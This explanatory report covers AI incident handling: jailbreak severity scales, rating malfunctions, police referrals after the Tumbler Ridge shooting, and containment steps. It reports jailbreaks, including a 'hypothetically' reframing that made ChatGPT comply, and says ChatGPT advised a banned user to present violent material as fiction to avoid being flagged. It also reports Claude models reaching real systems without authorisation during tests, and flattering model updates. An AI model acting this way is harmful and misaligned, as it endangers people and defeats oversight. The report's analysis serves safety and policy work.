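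The rater scores capability gain first, from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however simple or widely known it is. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. The company may then raise the level if it thinks the scores understate the danger, but it may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, no fix is possible in the near term, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with another unfixed one.

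Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a way of inserting commands to a database through a web form, is rated CJS-0 if common tutorials already contain it.

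Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw at that time, and assumes that no other tool could have found it, so the capability gain is large. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to do the same thing, the gain is zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and the level falls to CJS-0. This does not break the rule against lowering a level, because that rule only prevents a company from overriding the calculated score, and here the change in an axis score changes the calculation itself.

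Log4Shell also helps explain why the draft lets a company raise a severity level. A technique that finds only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which lowers its total. But one unknown flaw in software that runs on a huge number of servers could be a disaster, and Anthropic names this kind of discovery as a reason to override the total.

Measuring a jailbreak against current tools makes sense because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out, today's advanced capabilities may become commonplace. But if ten developers' models all share a weakness, each developer can correctly rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, because an attacker could use one of the other nine models. The score measures how much one jailbreak adds to the existing danger, which is useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it doesn't measure the total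 danger, which may have grown while the score fell.

The technique in the Amazon report would probably be rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's test results, since weaker models could do the same work. Without the rule about zero, its rating could have been much higher, because a three-word prompt is easy to use and discover. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether the rater gives 0 or 1 for capability gain. On 12 June, before anyone had published tests of other models, a cautious rater could have justified a 1.

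Anthropic wrote the draft after this dispute, and its own incident would score low, which is convenient for the company. But four days before Anthropic announced its criteria, CNAS had independently proposed a scheme that also treats access to already available capabilities as low severity.

Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity of a jailbreak. For the most severe class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. None of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak in a real attack, so the rater would have to account for that by raising the level afterwards.

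### Criticisms and rival scales

People in software security have already had a similar debate. Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a precedent. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea of a jailbreak scale but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. It cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that considers, among other things, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

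Resilient Cyber mainly criticises the CJS scale for ignoring where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. A developer cannot know the details of every deployment, so its business customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most of them not to, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores.

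Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that a common way to communicate approximate severity is still valuable. This is a fair reply for the June dispute, in which the company and the government had no shared terms. It is less convincing as a defence of using the scale to decide what to fix first, which is the use that went wrong with CVSS.

Another criticism is that a company rating jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to rate them low. The rule against lowering a score limits this only after the company has chosen the four numbers. Anthropic is drafting the scale with partners, including Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 technique. But some of the partners also sell AI models and would benefit from lenient ratings too.

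Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body, such as the security organisation OWASP, to maintain the scale. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers poisoned training data and misaligned agents. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so developers would still be involved.

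CNAS would have the government do the rating. Under its proposal, two agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. This would have produced the comparison with weaker models before an order rather than after it, provided that the agencies worked quickly. They would judge four things:

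- universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or several fields
- depth: whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation or extended autonomous work
- unlocks: how dangerous the material is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique

Depth can matter a great deal, but it has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works across fields. An early ChatGPT jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" worked on questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content, but Anthropic's breadth axis would count only the hacking. However, CNAS does not explain how to combine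 its four judgements, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity.

Other scales rate the output itself. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a system from the AI security group 0DIN that scores how much prohibited content a model produces, from 0 to 100 for each type of content. These scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. Measuring content is easier to automate than judging what an attacker gains, but it can give a high score to material that anyone could find in a library.

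In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that it resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four. If the Forum's members adopt the system, they will at least use the same terms. The objection to developers grading themselves still applies, because the Forum is an industry body.

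### Context and reach

A jailbreak scale rates a technique, but many incidents don't involve one. Security teams have traditionally judged incidents partly by the number of records exposed. Microsoft advises them to also consider the field in which the model is used, the people affected and the nature of the content. In its example, a model's inaccurate answer about trivia is a nuisance, but an inaccurate answer about medicine can injure someone. This advice fits malfunctions well because it does not assume an attacker. But Microsoft lets each organisation decide how much weight to give each factor, so two companies may rate the same incident differently.

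OpenAI rates covert influence operations, in which people secretly try to sway public opinion, by how far they spread. It uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) rates two operations near the low end of Category 4, meaning that they had spread to mainstream media. One produced articles and comments supporting an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The other placed articles about African politics on news websites, many of them under the name of an academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not appear to exist.

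Both operations did poorly on social media. The first typically got fewer than ten reactions to a Facebook post, and one of the second operation's pages had about 3,000 followers. They were rated Category 4 because news websites published some of their articles. The rating therefore reflects the furthest point an operation reached. This is easier to verify than how many people it persuaded, but the rating may exaggerate the effect of an article that hardly anyone read.

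The scale also applies only to influence operations. In the same report, OpenAI described a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but gave it no severity level. OpenAI warned that its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify. A rating of 4 would not help a company decide whether the scam or the Argentine operation deserved more investigators.

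### Rating an invented malfunction

Suppose an update makes a chatbot more encouraging. When users ask about weight loss, it sometimes praises two-week water fasts and urges people to continue when they mention feeling faint. No one jailbroke the chatbot or intended the harm. The company may not have tested for the problem, just as OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update.

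The chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and staff estimate that 200,000 of them ask about long fasts. Staff rerun 1,000 of these questions, and 20 of the replies encourage a dangerous fast, a failure rate of 2%. If each of the 200,000 asks once a week, about 4,000 people a week receive such a reply. The test was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 2,600 to 6,100 people a week. In a separate test of long conversations, where safeguards may weaken, the failure rate is 15%.

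Two members of staff now rate the incident from 1 to 3 on five factors.

| Factor | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1: only 0.2% of users ask about long fasts | 2: that is 200,000 people a week |
| Failure rate | 1: 2% of replies to single questions | 2: 15% in long conversations |
| Harm | 2: most people who follow the advice will feel weak or faint | 3: a long fast can cause fatal heart problems |
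| Reversibility | 1: most people recover once they eat | 3: nobody recovers from death, and an eating disorder can last for years |
| Vulnerability of users | 1: the typical user is a healthy adult | 3: people with eating disorders are especially likely to ask |
| Total | 6 | 13 |

If the company treats totals of 5 to 7 as low, 8 to 11 as medium and 12 to 15 as high, one rater scores the incident as low and the other as high. Both read the data correctly but disagree about whether to use numbers of people or percentages, which test resembles real use, and whether to rate the usual outcome or the worst plausible one.

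Written rules can settle some of the raters' disagreement in advance, much as Uber's staff follow a taxonomy to sort reports of sexual misconduct. The company could require raters to count people and to rate the worst plausible harm, which would bring the first rater's score closer to the second's. Their disagreement about vulnerability needs evidence, such as a sample of the conversations that shows how many users mention an eating disorder. It helps if both raters write down their reasons before they see each other's scores, because a single agreed score would hide that they had been rating different things.

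Adding the scores also creates a problem. The number of people who receive the bad advice is exposure multiplied by failure rate, so nobody receives it if the failure rate is zero, but this invented scale would still give the fault points for harm and vulnerability. The CJS scale avoids a similar mistake by stopping when capability gain is zero, and a scale for malfunctions could stop when exposure or failure rate is zero. It could also set a minimum level whenever death is a plausible outcome, so that a potentially fatal fault doesn't get a low rating because it affects few users.

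The CJS scale would wrongly rate this incident CJS-0, because instructions for fasting are easy to find and the capability gain is therefore zero. The danger comes from the chatbot's encouragement, especially for someone who might otherwise have stopped. The scale's criteria of ease of weaponization and discoverability don't apply, because there is no attacker and the person harmed is the user. Anthropic designed the scale only for cyber jailbreaks, so this isn't a flaw in it, but a company with no other scale would have to improvise when rating malfunctions.

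Cybersecurity malfunctions can also fall outside the scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. They were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, so there was nothing to jailbreak. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Comparing the severity of such cases requires judging matters that the four axes leave out, such as what a model did inside a system and whether the owner could undo it.

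A company also has to decide how to act while its raters still disagree. Acting on the higher rating protects users if the second rater is right about the fasting advice. But if that rating is too high, the response can hurt users, as it did those who lost access to Fable 5. The company can limit that harm by starting with a step that is easy to reverse, such as a temporary instruction not to encourage long fasts. A low internal rating would not excuse the company from reporting the incident to the authorities, because the law sets its own thresholds.

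## Deciding about users who may harm themselves or others

A severity rating helps a company decide how urgently to correct a fault that affects many people. But when one user describes a plan to shoot classmates or take an overdose, correcting the model may not be enough, because that person may go ahead whatever the chatbot replies. Staff then have to decide what to do about someone they know only from their messages.

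### The choices for one flagged account

OpenAI set out most of its options in its April 2026 community safety policy. It added several more on 30 October in the post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises. The table combines the policy and the post with OpenAI's rules on child abuse.

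| Response | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| No action | A reviewer finds no violation or a low risk of violence |
| Changed response | The chat shows signs of distress, or recent chats show warning signs of violence |
| Ended chat or paused account | The user seems to be fixating on violence; a pause may follow several ended chats |
| Warning | The user seeks child sexual abuse material |
| Ban | OpenAI decides that the user has committed a bannable offence |
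| Notice to a parent | Software and reviewers detect possible acute distress, or OpenAI bans the teenager for violence; the accounts must be linked |
| Notice to a trusted contact | An adult user may need support and has named someone in advance |
| Police referral | OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Child-abuse report | OpenAI identifies child sexual abuse material or a child in danger |

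OpenAI generally asks for more evidence as the consequences for the user become more serious. Software can end a chat by itself, and a mistake does the user little harm. Before referring a user to the police, OpenAI reviews the case and investigates it further, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. The April policy gives no figures for how many appeals against bans succeed.

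Warnings have a narrow role. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reported that people who look for child abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and may be permanently removed for repeated violations. When OpenAI finds a bannable offence involving violence, its policy is to revoke access immediately. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* gives no criteria for contacting the police.

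### Why self-harm takes a different route

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might report imminent threats against other people but was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Its stated reason, quoted in Mother Jones (2026), was respect for users' privacy.

Police referral is also impractical as a general response to suicide risk because so many users may be at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the company reported one in a hundred of them, police forces would receive 12,000 reports a week. ChatGPT can also give a suicidal user a hotline number or urge them to call a friend, whereas the intended victim of an attack isn't in the conversation and depends on someone else to pass on a warning.

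OpenAI treats minors differently from adults. Under rules it announced in September 2025, the company tries to reach the parents of an under-18 user in distress and, if it can't, contacts the authorities when harm is imminent, according to Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*. Parents with a linked account get an alert by email, text message or app notification. It gives them only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, not the conversation itself. As noted earlier, an outside study found that these alerts had failed in practice. The alerts also depend on the parent being able to help, which may not be the case if the teenager's distress comes from violence at home.

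OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact. Contacting someone the user chose is less intrusive than calling the police. But this works only if the user names someone in advance, and a person hiding suicidal thoughts from friends and family may not.

Classifying conversations as either self-harm or violence can also mislead reviewers. According to Mother Jones, suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings, and attackers often signal a wish to harm both themselves and others. A company that files a conversation with both signals under self-harm, and responds only with a hotline number, could miss the threat to other people.

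### Reports of child sexual abuse

Companies have much less discretion over child abuse material. US federal law requires online services to report it when they become aware of it, but not to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that reviews them and sends them to the police. An abuse image may itself be proof of a crime, whereas a violent message to a chatbot could be a threat, a story or a bad joke.

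OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency*, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. The number of images, videos and other pieces of content in those reports also rose by 69%, from 74,559 to 126,226.

These figures do not show that abuse rose by 69%. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and it counts an image again when it turns up in another account. It also counts supplemental reports, which give NCMEC more information about especially serious cases. ChatGPT gained users between the two periods, and better detection produces more reports even when behaviour stays the same. OpenAI announced another detection tool in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* in November 2026, so later totals may rise partly for that reason. Abuse may also have increased, but the totals are not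 enough to tell whether it did. They also combine reports about people who uploaded existing images with reports about people who tried to generate new ones.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

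OpenAI admitted the main facts about the ban when its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She said reviewers had considered a police referral but had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders had missed. OpenAI found it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary added that the company would have referred the first account under its newer criteria.

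In April Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Most of what outsiders know about the second account comes from Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed large parts of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban, and it reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged the content and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical. When it refused to describe a campus attack with a particular shotgun, she added the word "hypothetically" and it complied. OpenAI has not told Follman whether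 its systems ever flagged this account. If they did not, the chatbot's advice on how to present violent material may be one reason.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The province wants to secure help with rebuilding, including a new school, and to hold the company accountable for failing to notify the police (Government of British Columbia, 2026). By November there were 41 lawsuits (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

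The plaintiffs allege much more than OpenAI admits. They say that two employees who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. In the September complaints, they also allege that the company's global affairs team, which Chris Lehane leads and which handles public relations, overruled the two employees, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

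OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether investigators had recommended a referral. That allegation has some support outside the lawsuits, since the Wall Street Journal had reported months earlier that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. The claim about Lehane has much weaker public support.

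The parties also disagree about whether OpenAI had any legal duty to act. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT acted much like a psychotherapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument seems to apply more to ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar than to the decision by OpenAI's staff not to call the police.

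The parties also dispute where the cases should be heard. OpenAI argued in September that British Columbia courts should hear them because the witnesses and records are there, Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Eby blames OpenAI for the September lawsuits because it walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

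Some factual questions may soon be answered, because on 3 December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs will show what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote, but probably not what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other about it. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge's remark that the user had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". OpenAI had no parental alerts in June 2025. Since July 2026 it has notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, but only if the teenager has linked the account to theirs.

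### How OpenAI changed its referral criteria

In its August 2025 policy, published two months after the ban, OpenAI said it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The April 2026 policy is firmer and somewhat broader. OpenAI now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", omitting the words "serious physical".

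The most important change is that a referral no longer depends on the user stating a target, a means and a time. The August text did not list these elements, but O'Leary's account of the change implies that reviewers had been looking for them. A user might write for weeks about killing people at a school and ask how fast a shotgun can be reloaded, but never name a school or a date. The older criteria might have excluded that user, while the newer ones allow a referral.

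Both versions use the word "imminent" without explaining how soon the violence must be. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who reads the word strictly might still not refer that case, even though OpenAI now says it would.

It is also unclear when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date but did not get one. If the criteria changed before the shooting, reviewing old bans under them might have led OpenAI to refer Van Rootselaar's account in time. Solomon later announced that OpenAI would recheck previously flagged cases under the new standard, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

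### What the referral figures show

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day from more than a billion weekly users. The company gave no earlier figure (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria changed its behaviour. It also did not disclose which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests.

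OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged the man or he had been writing fiction with it.

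OpenAI may publish more data in its Community Safety Report. It plans to release the first edition, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027 and to update the report every six months. It has promised anonymised examples, "relevant data" and an account of how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

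### Whether OpenAI should refer more cases

The case for a lower threshold is based on how threat assessment works. Practitioners ask family, schools, doctors and the police about a person who has raised concern, because each tends to see only part of the problem. Other users can notice and report a threat on social media, but usually only the AI company can do so in a private chat. Mother Jones interviewed five leading practitioners in the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously, and several warned that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning. Their views are informed by real cases but do not measure how many attacks a lower threshold would prevent.

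Van Rootselaar's history gives reasons to think a report to police could have prevented the attack, and reasons to doubt it. Police had visited her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they also confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though these were not the guns she used. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. An officer who knew all this might have taken the chats more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers did. But local services had already seen many warning signs and had not prevented the attack. Mother Jones concludes that it is difficult to know whether a report would have made the difference.

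A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms, a problem that Michael German, a former FBI agent, raises about this kind of monitoring. The added cases would be weaker, on average, than those OpenAI already refers. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of 200 current referrals involve real plots, and a looser rule adds 1,800 referrals and uncovers five more plots, police would investigate ten people for each plot found under the current rule but 360 for each additional one. Some people would accept that to stop a school shooting. OpenAI has not published the real numbers, so nobody outside the company can make this calculation properly.

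In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) objects on privacy grounds that a duty to report at a lower threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same logic would extend to email, text messages and documents stored online. Governments already have ways to obtain chats, and in the first half of 2026 they sent OpenAI 146 requests for users' content and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's own referrals are now more frequent, at more than 200 in three months, and do not need a court's approval.

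Police contact can do harm. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI said that an unnecessary police visit can distress a person and their family. The harm could be worse if officers arrive expecting a gunman and find a teenager who has been writing horror stories. This is a reason to give officers the surrounding conversation, including the chatbot's replies, so they can judge the risk themselves.

People might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to report them. Someone who keeps violent thoughts private never sees the chatbot's suggestion to seek help, and the company loses a chance to notice the danger. This effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no conversations to count. It is probably a stronger objection to reporting suicidal users than to reporting people planning an attack, because many suicidal users are looking for someone to talk to.

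A lower threshold would not help when the company cannot see the conversation. OpenAI's business plans cover more than nine million users, and the terms of those plans largely prevent the company from seeing their chats. One threat-assessment leader told Mother Jones that most of the half-dozen chatbot cases he had seen involved possible violence in corporate workplaces.

Geist and Eby both want consistent standards for companies, but they disagree about the threshold. Eby called for a national rule on when companies must alert the authorities (Fortune, 2026). Geist would first make companies publish their criteria and the number of disclosures they make each year, and let governments set a common standard if the criteria prove too strict. Publication would provide the evidence needed to choose a threshold, but would not protect anyone in the meantime. Canada could require publication and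 set a national rule at the same time, starting with a threshold close to OpenAI's current one and adjusting it as companies publish their figures.

Some users will fall just below any threshold, and banning them may be a poor response. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending the person to another chatbot. Another source had often seen people get around bans and carry on. A banned user remains as dangerous as before, and the company may no longer be able to see what they are planning. The temporary pauses that OpenAI announced in October could work better, if a reviewer looks at the account again when the pause ends.

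## The first hours: roles, evidence and containment

When a fault in the model affects thousands of people, the total harm depends largely on what staff do in the first few hours. They declare an incident, name an owner, save the evidence, contain the harm, tell people what is happening, and hand the problem to whoever will look for its cause. Some of these steps overlap.

### Declaring an incident and naming an owner

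Declaring an incident takes a problem out of the ordinary queue and brings in people from several teams. Microsoft advises companies to make staff feel safe raising the alarm, because an unnecessary alarm does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. That reasoning holds as long as declaring an incident doesn't commit anyone to a drastic step. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was expensive because of the measure the government chose, not because Amazon's researchers had reported a concern.

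Microsoft's guidance also says staff should be able to carry out at least one containment step within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. A company could meet this target even if it had ignored complaints for a week before the declaration. Measuring from the first credible report would be stricter.

Someone then has to take charge. Microsoft's incident commander does not need to be the best technical expert in the room, but has to weigh the experts' advice and make decisions. Kumakaw uses the term "single-threaded owner", business jargon for a person who has only one job. The slides divide the work of Google's incident staff under four verbs:

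- coordinate: assemble the response teams, lead the strategy and act as the single owner
- communicate: run the main channels, notify executives, and keep one live document that everyone treats as the authoritative account
- control: set priorities according to the risks, keep the teams aligned, and speed up work where needed
- connect: understand the problem, look for effects on other products, and find gaps between separate response efforts

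One person can probably do all this in a small incident. In a large one, the owner may need to delegate communication, since writing updates for executives leaves less time for decisions. Connecting is the easiest part to neglect. Kumakaw gives the example of nudification, the use of AI to undress people in photographs. If a company's chatbot does this, someone has to check whether the same image model also runs in the company's phone app, on its website and in products that other businesses have built.

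The owner also needs the authority to act. An owner who has to ask the head of a product for permission to switch off a feature will lose time, especially if the feature is popular.

### Saving the evidence

Microsoft recommends containing the harm before investigating it, with the investigation running in parallel. But containment can destroy evidence. Once an engineer has edited the system prompt, for example, nobody can test the old one unless someone kept a copy. Staff should therefore take a quick snapshot before they change anything, and leave the analysis for later. To reproduce a harmful output they need:

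- the model version, meaning the exact build, because a company may update a model without changing its public name
- the system prompt as it stood at that moment, including any instructions that software added during the conversation
- the context, which is everything in the conversation up to the harmful output, with uploaded files and images
- the memory, meaning whatever the product carried over from the user's earlier chats
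- the tools that the model could use and what each one returned, since a web page it read may have changed
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words

Staff should also save the classifier scores and a record of what happened after each flag. In the Adam Raine case, these records could show whether a reviewer saw the flags. A user's screenshot contains almost none of this information.

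Even with a complete snapshot, if a prompt produces a harmful answer about once in a hundred tries, staff have to run it about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer again. They should also record observations, such as "the model praised a two-week fast at 14:05", separately from suspected causes, such as "the new prompt made it do this", which may turn out to be wrong.

Privacy protections limit what staff can save. Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early and strip out identities, which makes it harder to establish what a user saw. If a customer has a zero data retention agreement, the developer may have nothing to save and has to ask the customer for a copy. Microsoft wants companies to settle the conflict between privacy and preserving evidence before an incident. As a compromise, developers could keep flagged conversations longer than the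 rest, though this would not help with harms that no classifier flags.

### Choosing a containment step

Developers have not published a full account of how fast each containment step works or who may order it. The speeds below are rough estimates, and the last column gives a plausible division of authority.

| Step | Speed | Reach | Main side effect | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering single responses | Seconds, if the system already exists | Only conversations that a classifier flags | Needless caution in some harmless chats | Software, under rules set by safety staff |
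| Tightening a classifier | Minutes to change a threshold, days to retrain | Every product that the classifier covers | More harmless requests blocked | The safeguards team |
| Editing the system prompt | Minutes to hours, with brief testing | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Unrelated answers may change | The developer's model behaviour staff, or the business that wrote the prompt |
| Disabling a feature | Minutes, if a switch exists | Everyone who uses the feature | Legitimate users lose it too | The incident owner or the head of the product |
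| Rollback | Hours to days | Everyone on the faulty version | Improvements disappear, including safety fixes | Senior research and product managers |
| Withdrawing the model | Hours | Everyone | People and businesses that depend on it lose access | The chief executive or, in effect, a government |

A team can take several steps at once, such as tightening a classifier while engineers prepare a rollback, as long as someone records which measures are in force. Without that record, nobody will know which ones worked.

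The narrowest containment steps disrupt ordinary users least, but they depend on recognising harmful conversations, so they are a poor choice when the problem is that the classifier failed. Disabling a feature works even if nobody can tell good requests from bad ones. It suits severe harms that are hard to undo, such as sexual images of children, while a prompt edit may be enough for a chatbot that has become irritatingly flattering.

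Rollback requires an earlier version that is safe to return to. OpenAI had one when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A company must use another containment step if every version it has kept has the same fault, or if the old version has a security flaw that the new one fixed.

Microsoft accepts lists of blocked words and inputs as an emergency measure but calls them "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because adversaries adapt. If a filter blocks the word "bikini", a user can ask for a swimsuit instead.

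A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has far fewer ways to contain the harm. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or system prompt, and the developer cannot recall the copies. It can still change its own hosted version, publish a corrected model, warn people who use the old one and ask hosting sites to remove it, but these steps don't stop someone who wants to use the faulty model. A developer that plans to release weights therefore has to do more of its testing before release.

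### What each hour of delay costs

Suppose an update gives a chatbot a fault that appears in 0.12% of relevant conversations, and people hold 2,000,000 such conversations a day. The fault produces 2,400 bad outputs a day, or 100 an hour. If staff only prepare a rollback, and it takes effect 30 hours after the update, users receive 3,000 bad outputs.

Now suppose that staff also edit the system prompt at hour 6, and that the edit stops 70% of the bad outputs. Users receive 600 bad outputs in the first six hours and 720 over the next 24, at 30 an hour, for a total of 1,320. The edit has prevented 1,680 bad outputs, although it did not correct the model.

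Polishing the edit might not have helped. A version that stops 90% but arrives at hour 12 would allow 1,380, slightly more than the rough version at hour 6. A rollback at hour 10 would allow 1,000, fewer than either edit. Staff may worry that working on the prompt will delay the rollback, but in this example users would be worse off only if that work delayed it from hour 30 to after hour 86.

The edit can also cause needless refusals. If it makes the chatbot refuse 1% of the harmless conversations, that adds up to about 20,000 refusals over the 24 hours, or roughly 12 for each bad output it prevents. Most people would accept that many refusals to prevent outputs that encourage dangerous fasting, but few would accept them to prevent tasteless jokes.

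The example assumes that the fault produces bad outputs at a steady rate. When users discover a fault and enjoy exploiting it, the rate can rise quickly, and early action then prevents more harm than it would at a steady rate.

### Communicating and handing over

Staff in legal, engineering, customer support and communications all need to know what is happening, and they may contradict each other in public if they rely on different accounts, so Google uses a single live document. Microsoft advises responders to separate what they know from what they suspect, and to explain what they are doing about each. It argues that people can tolerate a problem but not uncertainty about whether anyone is in control. xAI did badly by that standard over the Grok images, since the best-known apology came from the chatbot at a user's request.

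Different audiences need different amounts of detail. Users need to know that a feature is off and when to expect an update. The engineers fixing the fault need the exact prompts that trigger it, but publishing those prompts too early would help people who want to misuse the model.

The first responders hand over to the people who will find the cause. Microsoft recommends written criteria for entering and leaving each stage, and a watch period after each one. The handover should list every temporary measure and name someone responsible for removing it. Otherwise, an emergency filter can keep blocking harmless requests for months after the permanent fix.

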